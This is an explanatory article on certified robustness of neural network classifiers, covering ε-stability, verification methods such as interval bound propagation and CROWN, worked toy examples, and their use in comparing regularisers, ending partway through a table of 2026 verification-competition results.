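# Certified robustness to input perturbations as a way to compare regularisers

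## What does it mean to certify a model's stability under input perturbation?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a trained model's prediction for one input stays the same under any change to that input up to a stated size. Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a neural network misclassify them. The network classifies the original images correctly, and the alterations are often too slight for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, and others broke many of them with better-aimed alterations. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) trace the turn towards proofs to that contest.

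Researchers can also use certificates to compare regularisers. A regulariser is anything added to training to restrain the model beyond fitting the data, such as a penalty on large weights. Several are thought to make models more stable. One way to test this is to train the same network several times, changing only the regulariser, and compare how much stability can be proved for each trained model.

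### Scores, margins and balls

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers, and computes one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. It predicts the class with the highest score. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each input is a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, so $x$ holds 784 numbers and there are ten scores. The margin is the lead of the predicted class $c$ over the runner-up:

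$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x).$$

Two common measures of the size of a change $\delta$ to an input $x$ are the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary straight-line length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For an image of two pixels, drawn with one axis per pixel, the $\ell_2$ ball is a disc and the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square.

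The difference between the two norms grows with the number of pixels. An $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit move by 0.1 at once, a change with an $\ell_2$ length of 2.8. An $\ell_2$ ball with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows one pixel to move by 0.1, or all of them by about 0.0036 each. A value of $\varepsilon$ therefore means little unless the norm is also given.

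### ε-stability

A model is ε-stable at $x$ if it predicts the same class everywhere in the ball:

$$\arg\max_j f_j(x') = \arg\max_j f_j(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) states this for two classes and the $\ell_2$ ball. The lead of $c$ over each rival, $f_c(x') - f_j(x')$, must stay above zero throughout the ball. We can check this by minimising the lead over the ball and seeing whether the minimum is positive.

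Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Take a two-pixel image $x = (0.8,\ 0.35)$ and two classes with scores $f_1 = 6x_1$ and $f_2 = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. The scores are 4.8 and 3.8, the model predicts class 1, and the margin is 1. The lead of class 1 is $3x_1 - 4x_2$, which falls fastest when the first pixel darkens and the second brightens. In the $\ell_2$ norm it falls by at most 5 per unit of distance, so the prediction holds up to a distance of $1/5 = 0.2$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm both pixels can move by the full amount, the lead falls by up to 7 per unit, and the prediction holds only up to $1/7 \approx 0.14$. These distances are the critical ε of the model at this input, the largest ε at which it is truly ε-stable. (At exactly that distance the two scores tie. Some authors leave the edge out of the ball for this reason.)

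The definition does not require the prediction to be correct, though many papers add that requirement. Li and colleagues ask that every point in the ball receive the true label, and Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, consider only inputs that the network classifies correctly. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) calls a prediction "stable" if it is unchanged and "robust" if it is both unchanged and correct. It also points out that a classifier which assigns every input to one class is stable everywhere but useless. A network approaches such a constant function when the penalty on its weights is strong enough, so a comparison of regularisers needs to report accuracy alongside stability.

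### Other meanings of ε and of "stability"

The notation is not fixed. A regression model outputs a number, a steering angle for instance, and the number will usually shift a little whenever the input does. "Unchanged" then has to become "changed by an acceptable amount". Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, write $R$ for the input radius and give ε to the tolerated change of output:

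$$|g(x + \delta) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 \le R.$$

Raising ε makes this condition easier to meet but makes the classification condition harder to meet, which can mislead anyone comparing figures across papers. Not all regression work uses ε this way. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) also deals with continuous outputs, but it uses ε for the input distance and δ for the change in output. From here on, ε always means the input distance.

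The word "stability" causes more trouble. In statistics and learning theory it usually refers to the training data. An algorithm is stable in this sense, called algorithmic stability, if its output barely moves when someone removes or replaces a few training examples and trains again. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, measure it for the removal of one example by

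$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\mathcal{A}(z) - \mathcal{A}(z_{-i})\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{A}(z)$ is the output after training on the data set $z$, and $z_{-i}$ is the same data without example $i$. In ε-stability the model stays put and the input moves. In algorithmic stability the model itself changes.

Algorithmic stability, which concerns changes to the training data, is easy to confuse with stability under input perturbation when discussing regularisers, because regularisation has proven benefits for the former. Barber and Samworth mention strongly convex regularised problems as a class where stability to changes in the data is provable. That result does not limit how fast the trained model's scores change with its input. The terms are also similar. *Stable and Fair Classification* (2019) uses "prediction stability" for what happens when one training sample changes, while Urban's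 lecture slides, *Static Analysis for Machine Learning* (2024), use "local prediction stability" for ε-stability.

Stability can also describe a single neuron. Most networks in this literature consist of ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an incoming value $z$. Such a neuron is on when $z$ is positive and off otherwise. It is stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every input in the ball, and unstable otherwise. One of Urban's worked examples has two inputs that each range from 0 to 1. In the first layer, one neuron receives values between 4 and 6 and another receives values between 3 and 4, so both are always on. A later neuron receives $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 1, so it is unstable.

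Neuron stability and ε-stability can occur without each other. If every neuron is stable, the network is linear across the ball, but its predicted class can still change within the ball, as in the two-pixel example. The predicted class may also stay the same throughout a ball where hundreds of neurons are unstable. Unstable neurons matter because they make ε-stability harder to prove, and a regulariser can change how many there are.

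### Certificates and attacks

An attack searches the ball for a point where the prediction differs. Finding one disproves ε-stability, but a failed search is inconclusive because a better search might have found such a point. A certificate proves that no such point exists, so no attack within the ball can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

A verifier is a program that tries to find certificates. A sound deterministic verifier never certifies an input that has a counterexample, but a probabilistic one may, with a small probability that the user fixes in advance (Li and colleagues give 0.1% as an example). Li and colleagues note that when a verifier cannot certify an input, either the model is not stable there or the method is too loose to prove that it is. Exact methods resolve this ambiguity but take too long on networks of ordinary size, so most certificates rely on conservative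 approximations.

The two-pixel model shows how this produces different numbers. Suppose a cautious method bounds the two scores separately. In the $\ell_2$ norm $f_1$ changes by at most 6 per unit of distance and $f_2$ by at most 5, so their difference changes by at most 11, and the method certifies a radius of $1/11 \approx 0.09$. The true critical ε is 0.2. The proof is correct but wasteful, because the scores share a term, $3x_1$, which cancels when one subtracts them. Now suppose a lazy attack alters only the first pixel. It has to darken that pixel by slightly more than $1/3$ before class 2 overtakes. In general,

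$$\text{certified radius} \;\le\; \text{critical } \varepsilon \;\le\; \text{size of the smallest successful attack}.$$

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), Hein and Andriushchenko give a proved lower bound and an adversarial upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision for a given input. The exact size of that perturbation, the critical ε, is usually unknown for a real network. Kielhöfer and colleagues remark that it is hard to determine exactly and that researchers often settle for a lower bound.

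Surviving random noise is weak evidence about a model's critical ε, so noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. In the median pair, a gradient-guided attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, at up to twice the length of the smallest successful attack they had found for it, and the prediction changed on 0.17% of those images. At up to five times the length of that attack, the figure was 2.57%. They also prove that, near a flat decision boundary, the chance that a random perturbation changes the prediction shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A model can therefore be stable under noise with very high probability and still fail ε-stability at a small ε.

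### The regularisers

Most regularisers add a term to the loss that training minimises, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ which the experimenter chooses. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty adds the sum of their absolute values:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i w_i^2 \quad \text{(weight decay)}, \qquad \lambda \sum_i |w_i| \quad \text{(L1)}.$$

Weight decay pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard on small and large weights, and drives many of them to exactly zero.

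Dropout has no penalty term. During training it switches off each hidden neuron at random with probability $p$ and scales up the ones that remain, so that an output $h_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{r_i}{1-p}\, h_i, \qquad r_i = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 1.$$

With dropout, every neuron is on at test time. Neither dropout nor the two weight penalties refers to the input, so any effect they have on ε-stability is a by-product.

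The Jacobian penalty aims at input sensitivity directly. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of slopes $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$, one for each pairing of a score with a pixel. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add the sum of its squared entries, averaged over a batch of $N$ training inputs:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \|J(x_k)\|_F^2.$$

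For a linear model $J$ is the weight matrix itself, and the penalty is the same as weight decay. In a deep network they differ. (The name is not quite settled: *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) applies "Jacobian penalization" to slopes with respect to the weights.)

The spectral-norm penalty works layer by layer. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the penalty is

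$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{l} \sigma_{\max}(W_l)^2.$$

In a plain ReLU network, the product of these factors is an upper bound on the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change per unit change of input. This bound holds everywhere but is often far too high. The Jacobian penalty acts on the actual slopes, but only at the training points, while a certificate requires a bound on the slope over a whole ball.

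The choice of regulariser can change a model a good deal with little effect on its accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues trained one small convolutional network on MNIST with different regularisers, five runs each. Test accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 99.2%, but the average size of the Jacobian on test images was 32.9 with no regulariser, 21.5 with dropout, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with the Jacobian penalty. The Jacobian gives only the slope at each image, so a thirtyfold drop in its size does not imply a thirtyfold gain in certified radius.

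### The comparison

An experiment would settle how regularisers compare on certified robustness if it trained one model per regulariser with the same data, architecture and loss, certified each model on the same test inputs with the same verifier, ε and norm, and ranked the regularisers by the result. Hein and Andriushchenko did a version of this with a network of one hidden layer. They compared weight decay, dropout and their own cross-Lipschitz penalty, which penalises the slopes of the differences between class scores. They tried two learning rates and four strengths for each method.

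Researchers comparing regularisers can easily neglect to tune them all in the same way. Hoffman and colleagues took their weight-decay strength and dropout rate from reference implementations, but chose the strength of the Jacobian penalty partly for its performance under white noise. That choice may explain some of the advantage they report for the Jacobian penalty under perturbation.

One can run the same design without proofs. *DREG* (2026) crosses six options (dropout, weight decay, spectral normalisation, two gradient-type penalties and no regulariser) with eight datasets, clean and corrupted, for 960 runs. Its own penalty and spectral normalisation performed best, and the others stayed close to the baseline. Such a result covers only the corruptions tested. Certification covers every point in the perturbation ball, but the number it produces depends on the verifier as well as the model.

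That price can be steep. Hein and Andriushchenko also ran their comparison on MNIST with kernel classifiers, an older family of models that score an input by its similarity to the training examples. These are the average $\ell_2$ distances, where larger is better in both columns:

| Regulariser | Proved radius | Adversarial change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 2.39 |
| Standard kernel penalty | 0.058 | 1.91 |
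| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.045 | 3.12 |

The standard penalty ranks first of the three by proved radius but last by adversarial change, where the cross-Lipschitz penalty ranks first. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the small radii to a loose bound, which is plausible because the adversarial changes are 30 to 70 times larger. The true critical ε lies somewhere between the proved radius and the adversarial change, and that range is wide enough that the true values could follow either ranking.

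## How is a certificate computed for a network that is already trained?

A verifier takes a network with fixed weights, an input $x$, a norm and an ε. For each rival class $j$ it computes a number that the lead of the predicted class $c$ over $j$ cannot fall below anywhere in the ball:

$$\underline{m}_j(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \min_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(f_c(x') - f_j(x')\big).$$

If this lower bound is positive for every rival, the model is ε-stable at $x$. The calculation uses only the final weights, so it works the same way for a network trained with dropout and one trained with weight decay. The exact minimum is expensive to find, and methods differ in how far they fall short of it and how long they take. Four deterministic methods, roughly from crude and fast to exact and slow, are division of the margin by a Lipschitz constant, interval bound propagation, linear relaxation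 and complete verification. (Randomised smoothing, whose certificates hold with a stated probability, works on a different principle.)

### Two models with one input

The choice of method can reverse a comparison between two models. Take two classifiers with a single input number $x$ and two classes, both of which predict class 1 at $x = 0$. Their leads over class 2 are

$$m_A(x) = 2 - \mathrm{relu}(x+1) + \mathrm{relu}(x), \qquad m_B(x) = 1.2 - 0.6\,\mathrm{relu}(x).$$

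At $x = 0$ the margin is 1 for model A and 1.2 for model B. Model A's margin is 2 for $x$ below −1 and falls to 1 as $x$ goes from −1 to 0. Above 0, both neurons grow at the same rate and cancel, so the margin stays at $2 - (x+1) + x = 1$ and model A never changes class. Model B's margin shrinks by 0.6 for every unit of $x$ above 0 and reaches zero at $x = 2$, so its critical ε is 2. With only one input, the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls are the same interval, from −ε to ε.

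So A is the more stable model, although B has the larger margin at the input itself.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

If a lead of $m$ can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it lasts for a distance of at least $m/L$. Usually, though, $L$ refers to the whole vector of scores, and then the formula needs an extra factor. The lead $f_c - f_j$ is the product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 at $c$, −1 at $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so in the $\ell_2$ norm the lead changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ per unit, and the certified radius is

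$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, two scores can each move by $L$ in opposite directions, so the divisor becomes $2L$. *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound for networks with $L = 1$, where the certified radius is half the margin. Each neuron in these networks outputs the $\ell_\infty$ distance between its inputs and its weights, plus a constant. Its output cannot change faster than its input, so one forward pass is enough to certify an image.

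An ordinary network comes with no such guarantee, so the verifier has to bound $L$ from the weights. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. It is valid because ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and because, when one function feeds another, the Lipschitz constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants (see the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). For other neuron types, the product must also include their constants. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, a constant of 1 when the exact value is 1/4. In a network with three sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 would shrink the certified radius by a factor of 64.

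In model A the weights into the two neurons are 1 and 1, and the weights out of them are −1 and 1. Each pair forms a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, so the product of the lengths is 2 and the certified radius is $1/2$. (The output here is already the lead, so the extra $\sqrt{2}$ drops out.) The steepest slope of the lead in A is actually 1, and a verifier that used this slope would certify a radius of 1. For B both calculations give $1.2/0.6 = 2$.

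The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko improves on the product bound in two ways. It bounds the slope of each lead $f_c - f_j$ directly, so terms that the two scores share can cancel, and it does so only near $x$. Let $L_j(R)$ be the steepest slope of the lead over class $j$ within distance $R$ of $x$:

$$L_j(R) = \max_{\|y - x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla (f_c - f_j)(y)\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

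Here $\nabla (f_c - f_j)$ is the list of slopes of the lead with respect to the inputs. The condition on $q$ pairs each norm for the perturbation with a matching norm for the slopes. For $p = 2$ the match is $q = 2$, and for $p = \infty$ it is $q = 1$, the sum of absolute values. The certified radius is

$$r = \max_{R > 0}\; \min\Big\{ R,\; \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j(R)} \Big\}.$$

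The proof is short. Suppose that a perturbation δ changes the class from $c$ to $j$. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ the lead of $c$ over $j$ must then fall from $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ to zero or below. The fall equals the integral of the slope along the line, and Hölder's inequality limits the contribution of each stretch to its length times the size of the slope there:

$$f_c(x) - f_j(x) \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p \int_0^1 \|\nabla (f_c - f_j)(x + t\delta)\|_q \, dt.$$

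Replacing the integral by the largest slope in the ball of radius $R$, then dividing by that slope, gives the fraction in the theorem. This step is valid only for perturbations no longer than $R$, so $R$ also caps the result. A smaller ball tends to have gentler slopes but a lower cap, and the outer maximum over $R$ gives the best compromise.

For a linear classifier the bound is exact. In the two-pixel model with scores $6x_1$ and $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the slopes of the lead are 3 and −4, so the theorem gives the critical values, $1/5$ in the $\ell_2$ norm and $1/7$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The formula with $\sqrt{2}\,L$ gives only 0.10 in the $\ell_2$ norm, because $L$ is the spectral norm of the weights, about 7.02.

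A global constant depends on the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions would make its global constant large, so a certificate computed from that constant would be poor even deep inside a flat region. In their experiments, local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

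The hard part is bounding the maximum over a whole ball. Hein and Andriushchenko do this for kernel classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer. The networks use a smoothed version of ReLU because their theorem requires slopes that change continuously. The amount of computation grows quickly with more layers because nearly every path through the network needs separate treatment. For the kernel classifiers, they bound a sum over all pairs of training points term by term, which they call pessimistic. This loose bound is why the proved radii in their MNIST comparison are small.

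Models A and B have kinks where the slope jumps, but generalised slopes, which Luo and colleagues describe, extend the argument to ReLU. On model A the local theorem does no better than the exact global constant. Every ball around 0 includes part of the stretch between −1 and 0, where the slope has size 1, so the certified radius is 1. Yet the lead grows on that stretch as $x$ moves away from 0, which the theorem doesn't take into account because it uses only the size of the slope, not its direction.

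Li and colleagues place general Lipschitz bounds last in tightness among the deterministic methods they rank, but add that the bounds can be tight for networks with special regularisation that keeps the Lipschitz bound small. A spectral-norm penalty shrinks the product of layer norms by which the crudest certificate divides, so using that certificate to compare regularisers is likely to give the penalty an advantage.

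### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every neuron through the network. With an $\ell_\infty$ ball the limits of each input are $x_i - \varepsilon$ and $x_i + \varepsilon$. Suppose that a layer computes $z = Wh + b$ from incoming values $h$ that lie between $l$ and $u$. IBP works with the midpoints μ and the half-widths ρ of these ranges:

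$$\mu = \frac{l + u}{2}, \quad \rho = \frac{u - l}{2}, \qquad \mu' = W\mu + b, \quad \rho' = |W|\,\rho,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ without its minus signs. The limits for $z$ are $\mu' - \rho'$ and $\mu' + \rho'$. A ReLU then turns each pair of limits into $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$, and the next layer starts from there. For an $\ell_2$ ball only the first layer changes: a neuron with weights $w$ has the limits $w \cdot x + b \pm \varepsilon \|w\|_2$.

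At the last layer, the verifier should subtract the weights of class $j$ from those of class $c$ before it applies the formula. Otherwise it ignores whatever the two scores have in common, as in the two-pixel example. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

For model A and an interval from −ε to ε, the steps are:

- The first neuron receives between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$, so $\mathrm{relu}(x+1)$ is at most $1 + \varepsilon$.
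- The second neuron receives between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is at least 0.
- The lead is therefore at least $2 - (1 + \varepsilon) + 0 = 1 - \varepsilon$.

This is positive for every ε below 1, so IBP certifies A to radius 1. In B, the single neuron outputs at most ε, so the lead is at least $1.2 - 0.6\varepsilon$. The certified radius is therefore 2, and IBP ranks B above A.

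The bound for A combines the largest value of $\mathrm{relu}(x+1)$, which occurs only at $x = \varepsilon$, with the smallest value of $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, which occurs only at $x \le 0$. No single $x$ produces both. When $x > 0$, the two neurons increase together and their effects on the lead cancel, but IBP computes each neuron's range separately, so it does not account for the cancellation. B's interval bound is exact because B has only one neuron, so there is nothing to cancel.

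The same thing happens on a larger scale in real networks. The limits of each neuron are exact in the first layer. In later layers, the calculation introduces slack by adding neurons as if all of them could reach their worst values at once, and this slack usually compounds from layer to layer.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps a record of how each neuron depends on the input. A stable neuron needs no approximation, since it outputs either 0 or $z$ throughout the ball. For an unstable neuron, with $l < 0 < u$, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

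$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the values of the ReLU at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 keeps it on or below the ReLU.

CROWN, a standard method of this kind, works backwards from the lead. Where a neuron adds to the lead, CROWN substitutes its lower line, and where a neuron subtracts from the lead, CROWN substitutes its upper line. It then writes each $z$ in terms of the layer before and repeats the substitution until only the input remains:

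$$f_c(x') - f_j(x') \;\ge\; a \cdot x' + b \quad \text{throughout the ball}.$$

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the ball is $a \cdot x + b - \varepsilon \|a\|_q$, where $q$ is paired with $p$ as in the Lipschitz theorem. If this value is positive, the proof is complete. Any terms that cancel do so during the substitution, before the minimum is taken.

The lines require limits $l$ and $u$ for every neuron, which CROWN obtains by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, the amount of computation grows with the square of the layer width for intervals and with the cube for linear relaxation. For layers 250 neurons wide, linear relaxation therefore takes about 250 times as much computation.

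On model A, take ε up to 1 first. The first neuron is then always on and equals $x + 1$ exactly. The second is unstable and adds to the lead, so its lower line $\alpha x$ applies. The lead is at least $2 - (x+1) + \alpha x$, and with $\alpha = 1$ this is 1 whatever the value of $x$. When ε exceeds 1, the first neuron is unstable too. It subtracts from the lead, its limits are $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$, and its upper line is $(1+\varepsilon)(x+\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$. Collecting terms gives

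$$m_A(x) \;\ge\; \frac{3 - \varepsilon}{2} + \left(\alpha - \frac{1 + \varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}\right) x.$$

The best slope is $\alpha = (1+\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$, which removes $x$ from the bound and leaves $(3 - \varepsilon)/2$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, for example, this slope is $3/4$ and the lead is at least $1/2$. The bound stays positive until $\varepsilon = 3$, so linear relaxation with optimised slopes certifies A to radius 3.

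A poor choice of slope can shrink the certified radius. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound on A is $1 - \varepsilon$, the same as from IBP, and the radius is 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is $2 - \varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, and the radius is 2. A common fixed rule uses slope 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and slope 0 otherwise. The second neuron has limits $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so $u = -l$ and the rule picks slope 0. The optimised version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid proof, so the certificate holds wherever the search stops.

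For B, the upper line of the neuron is $(x + \varepsilon)/2$, so the lead is at least $1.2 - 0.3(x + \varepsilon)$. This bound is smallest at $x = \varepsilon$, where it equals $1.2 - 0.6\varepsilon$. It reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 2$, so the certified radius is again 2. Linear relaxation with optimised slopes ranks A first.

The bound is still loose for A. At $\varepsilon = 4$ it is $-1/2$, while the smallest lead in the ball is 1. The upper line for $\mathrm{relu}(x+1)$ is far above the corner of the ReLU. At $x = 0$ the line has the value 2.5, while the neuron outputs 1.

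### Complete verification

Branch and bound removes this slack by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and considers separately the case where it is on and the case where it is off. It bounds the lead in each case by linear relaxation. A case with a positive bound needs no more work, and the verifier splits the others again on another neuron. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and the verifier can compute the minimum lead exactly. The process therefore always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but it may take a long time.

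For model A at $\varepsilon = 4$, one split on the neuron $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is enough:

- If $x \ge 0$, the neuron outputs $x$. The other neuron receives between 1 and 5, so it is always on, and the lead is exactly $2 - (x+1) + x = 1$.
- If $x \le 0$, the neuron outputs 0. The other neuron receives between −3 and 1, so it outputs at most 1, and the lead is at least $2 - 1 = 1$.

Both bounds are positive. With the same two lines, a complete verifier can certify A for any ε. For B at $\varepsilon = 2.5$, the part with $x \ge 0$ has a minimum of −0.3 at $x = 2.5$, so this point is a genuine counterexample.

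In this example the split neuron receives $x$ itself, so each case is half of the interval. In a deep network, a split on a hidden neuron restricts the input only indirectly. β-CROWN adds a term to the linear bound for the condition that the neuron is on or off, gives that term an adjustable weight β, and tunes β together with the slopes.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) leaves the choice of cases to a general-purpose optimisation solver. Each unstable neuron, with incoming value $z$ and output $h$, gets a switch $d$ that must be 0 or 1:

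$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,d, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - d).$$

With $d = 1$ the four conditions force $h = z$, and with $d = 0$ they force $h = 0$. The solver then looks for the smallest lead possible under these conditions. If $d$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions allow every point between the ReLU and the upper line of the linear relaxation. The linear relaxation is therefore the exact problem without the requirement that the switches be whole numbers.

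Complete verification is NP-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast in the worst case. With 50 unstable neurons there can be $2^{50}$ combinations to check, or about $10^{15}$, though good bounds usually rule out most of them early. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify. A fast method's radius may be close to the complete verifier's on one network and far below it on another, so scaling its results by a constant cannot correct a comparison between networks.

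These are the certified radii of the two models under each method:

| Method | Model A | Model B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, product of norms | 0.5 | 2 | B |
| Lipschitz, local slope | 1 | 2 | B |
| IBP | 1 | 2 | B |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Linear relaxation, optimised slope | 3 | 2 | A |
| Complete verification | No limit | 2 | A |

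Every radius in the table is valid, but how the models rank depends on whether the certification method accounts for neurons whose values change together.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network as an equivalent one in which some previously stable neurons are unstable. The predictions and the critical ε stay the same at every input, but the proofs become harder. The competition uses the rewritten networks as test problems.

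### Three verdicts and the search for a radius

Each verifier run tests an input at one ε and returns one of three verdicts. The verdict is "proved" if every lower bound is positive, and "refuted" if the verifier, or an attack it ran first, found a point in the ball with a different class. If the verifier reached neither result within its limits, the verdict is "undecided".

An incomplete method such as IBP can only prove that an input is robust or leave it undecided. At $\varepsilon = 2$ its bound for model A is −1, which leaves the input undecided even though no counterexample exists at any distance. A complete verifier leaves an input undecided only when it runs out of time or memory.

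To get a certified radius, the experimenter repeats the verification at different values of ε. A model that is stable at one ε is stable at every smaller ε, so binary search works. The search starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound that is certainly high enough, such as 1 for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, because an $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\varepsilon = 1$ contains every possible image. Each step tests the midpoint and raises the lower bound to it if the verifier finds a proof, or lowers the upper bound to it if not.

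Take model A, linear relaxation with optimised slopes, and an arbitrary ceiling of 10. The bound is $(3 - \varepsilon)/2$ for ε above 1, and the search runs as follows:

| Step | ε | Bound | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | No |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.75 | −0.375 | No |
| 4 | 3.125 | −0.063 | No |
| 5 | 2.8125 | 0.094 | Yes |
| 6 | 2.96875 | 0.016 | Yes |

After six steps, the certified radius is about 2.97, close to the method's limit of 3. Each further step halves the remaining gap. The plain Lipschitz formula gives a radius directly, without a search.

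With a complete verifier the ceiling has a firmer meaning. A refutation shows that the critical ε lies below it, and the ceiling can drop at once to the distance of the counterexample, which is often well inside the ball. An undecided run moves neither limit with certainty. The search then ends with two numbers, the largest ε proved and the smallest ε refuted, and the critical ε lies somewhere between them. Reporting only the lower number is safe as a certificate, but it makes an input that took too long look the same as one that is truly fragile. (Papers also differ in names here. Zhang and colleagues call the critical ε the robust radius, and set it to zero when the model misclassifies the input.)

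The search multiplies the computing time. Six steps on 1,000 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per run, could take almost seven days on one machine. Fixing a single ε and counting the proofs would take only a sixth of that time.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same problems and hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains the rules. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Whoever proposes a set of tasks chooses the time limits, which can total at most six hours per set, for example 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided task earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

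α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It combines most of the techniques above. It runs linear relaxation with optimised slopes on a graphics processor, splits on neurons with the β terms, adds further linear constraints to tighten the bounds, and uses MIP on smaller networks.

The smallest network in that competition had about 100 parameters and the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, had 138 million. The VGG-16 figure overstates what the field can verify, because some of the tasks for that network perturb only a single pixel. The classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small colour photographs with 100 and 200 classes, had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers had only about 70,000. Their proposers cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify, and the resulting networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10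 test images correctly.

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, this time among 13 tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In second place, with 3,108 tasks settled, came vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

The overall rate of 94% mixes easy and hard sets. For the ACAS Xu networks, which give aircraft turn advisories and have five inputs and 300 neurons each, three tools settled all 186 tasks. The CIFAR-100 set is closer to what a comparison of regularisers would involve. It has two networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, 100 images for each and a limit of 100 seconds. The proposers first removed the images that plain CROWN could certify, so the remaining ones are hard. These are some of the 2026 results:

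| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 40 |
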